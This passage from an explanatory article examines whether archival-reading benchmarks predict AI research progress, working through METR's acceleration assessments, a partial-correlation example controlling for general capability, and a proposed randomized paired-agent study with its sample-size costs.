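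Measuring the speed of research as a whole is harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 1.9 figure also comes from benchmark scores, so using it to check whether benchmarks predict research progress would be circular.

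### Better models are better at almost everything

Suppose a researcher did have both sets of data for 20 agents, and found a correlation of 0.85 between their scores on an archival test and the share of research tasks they completed, where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly. This would prove little, because the best models tend to score higher than weak ones on nearly every test. A set of chess puzzles might have predicted the research results just as well.

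Comparing scores over time has the same flaw. OpenAI's completion rate for the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Any benchmark where models improved steadily over those months would appear to predict that increase.

Partial correlation is the usual way to deal with this. It measures how closely two things go together after removing what a third one explains:

partial correlation = (*a* − *b* × *c*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

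Here *a* is the correlation between the archival test and the research results, *b* is the correlation between the archival test and general capability, and *c* is the correlation between the research results and general capability. If *a* is 0.85, *b* is 0.92 and *c* is 0.90, the result is

(0.85 − 0.92 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.022 / 0.171 ≈ 0.13.

In this invented example, general capability explains nearly all of the correlation between archival scores and research results. It accounts for 81% of the variation in research results on its own (0.90²), and adding the archival score raises that to 81.3%. The archival test would still be a good test of archival work, but it would add almost nothing to a general index for forecasting how well AI can automate science.

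Even the partial correlation of 0.13 would be very uncertain. With 20 agents, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.55, and excluding zero would take more than 230 agents. The real number is higher because models from the same company resemble each other. Small changes in the inputs would also change the estimate a lot. A raw correlation of 0.88 would give a partial correlation of 0.30, while 0.82 would make it slightly negative.

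If random error made up 5% of the variation in the measure of general capability, correcting for that error would change the 0.13 to −0.17. A general index that includes tests of reading and search also measures part of the archival skill, so adjusting for it risks removing some of that skill. The researcher should use an index that leaves those tests out.

Archival scores vary for reasons other than general capability. For example, a small Gemini model easily beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the Swiss business letters in the RISE benchmark. A study could use differences like this.

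### A study that could settle it

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a design worth borrowing. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, then gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Participants using Fable took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment prevented the better researchers from choosing the better model. The pilot covered only one programming task.

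A larger study could test archival scores as follows:

1. Find ten pairs of agents. The two agents in each pair should have about the same general capability but very different archival scores.
2. Ask research groups in economic history, epidemiology, experimental biology and mathematics to submit tasks from their current projects, and draw a random sample. The groups should not know which agents will take part, so they can't choose tasks to suit them.
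3. Assign agents to tasks at random, with the same time limit and budget, and hide each agent's identity from the researchers who judge its work.
4. Record whether the agent finished unaided and how many hours a person needed to bring the result up to standard. A year later, have another group check a random sample of the findings.
5. Publish the predictions before the study starts. If archival skill matters in its own right, the agent with the higher archival score should do better by a wide margin in economic history, by less in epidemiology and by almost nothing in mathematics.

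The mathematics tasks help detect a mistake in the pairing. If the agents with high archival scores also won clearly in mathematics, they were probably more capable in general. To support the idea that archival skill helps, they would have to win consistently in economic history. If archival skill made no difference, they would come out ahead in at least nine of the ten pairs by chance about 1% of the time.

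Reliably distinguishing a 46% completion rate from a 35% one takes about 310 attempts by each agent. Comparing a pair of agents in each of four fields would therefore take 2,480 attempts, and judges would spend 1,240 hours on them at half an hour each. Giving both agents in a pair the same tasks would reduce the number of attempts needed.

A cheaper experiment would use a single model and change only how well it reads documents. Parsed text raised agents' scores in *OfficeQA Pro*, so a researcher could give the same agent real research tasks from several fields, supply parsed text for a random half of the attempts, and see in which fields the completion rate rises. General capability could not explain the difference, because the model would be the same throughout. This experiment would test only reading, so the researcher would still need pairs of agents that differ in how well they judge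 sources to find out whether that ability matters too.
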